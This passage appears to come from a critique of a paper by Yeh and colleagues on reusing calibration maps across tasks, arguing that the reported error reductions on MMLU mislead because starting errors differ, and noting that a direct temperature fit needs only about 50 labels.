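One of the other apparent wins is doubtful. On MMLU, the TruthfulQA map reduced the ECE by 60%, while the local map reduced it by 47%. But the paper's absolute figures imply different starting errors. The ECE fell from 0.33 to about 0.13 with the TruthfulQA map and from 0.21 to about 0.11 with the local map, so the local map's final error was lower.

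Yeh and colleagues suggest that a local map can be unreliable when the new task shows only a weak bias, and that a map from a task with a stronger bias in the same direction then does better. This doesn't fit the TruthfulQA result very well, because the bias there was not weak, with token probabilities too high by 23 points on average. The rewriting may partly explain the result. The model was more overconfident on SQuAD, so the SQuAD map probably lowers confidence more than the local map does, which would help if the rewritten replies still sounded too sure.

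A calibration map fitted on one task works on another only if the model errs in the same direction on both, and by a similar amount. With about 50 labels from the new task, a developer can check the direction by comparing average confidence with accuracy, provided the bias is large. Those labels are also enough to fit a temperature directly on the new task.
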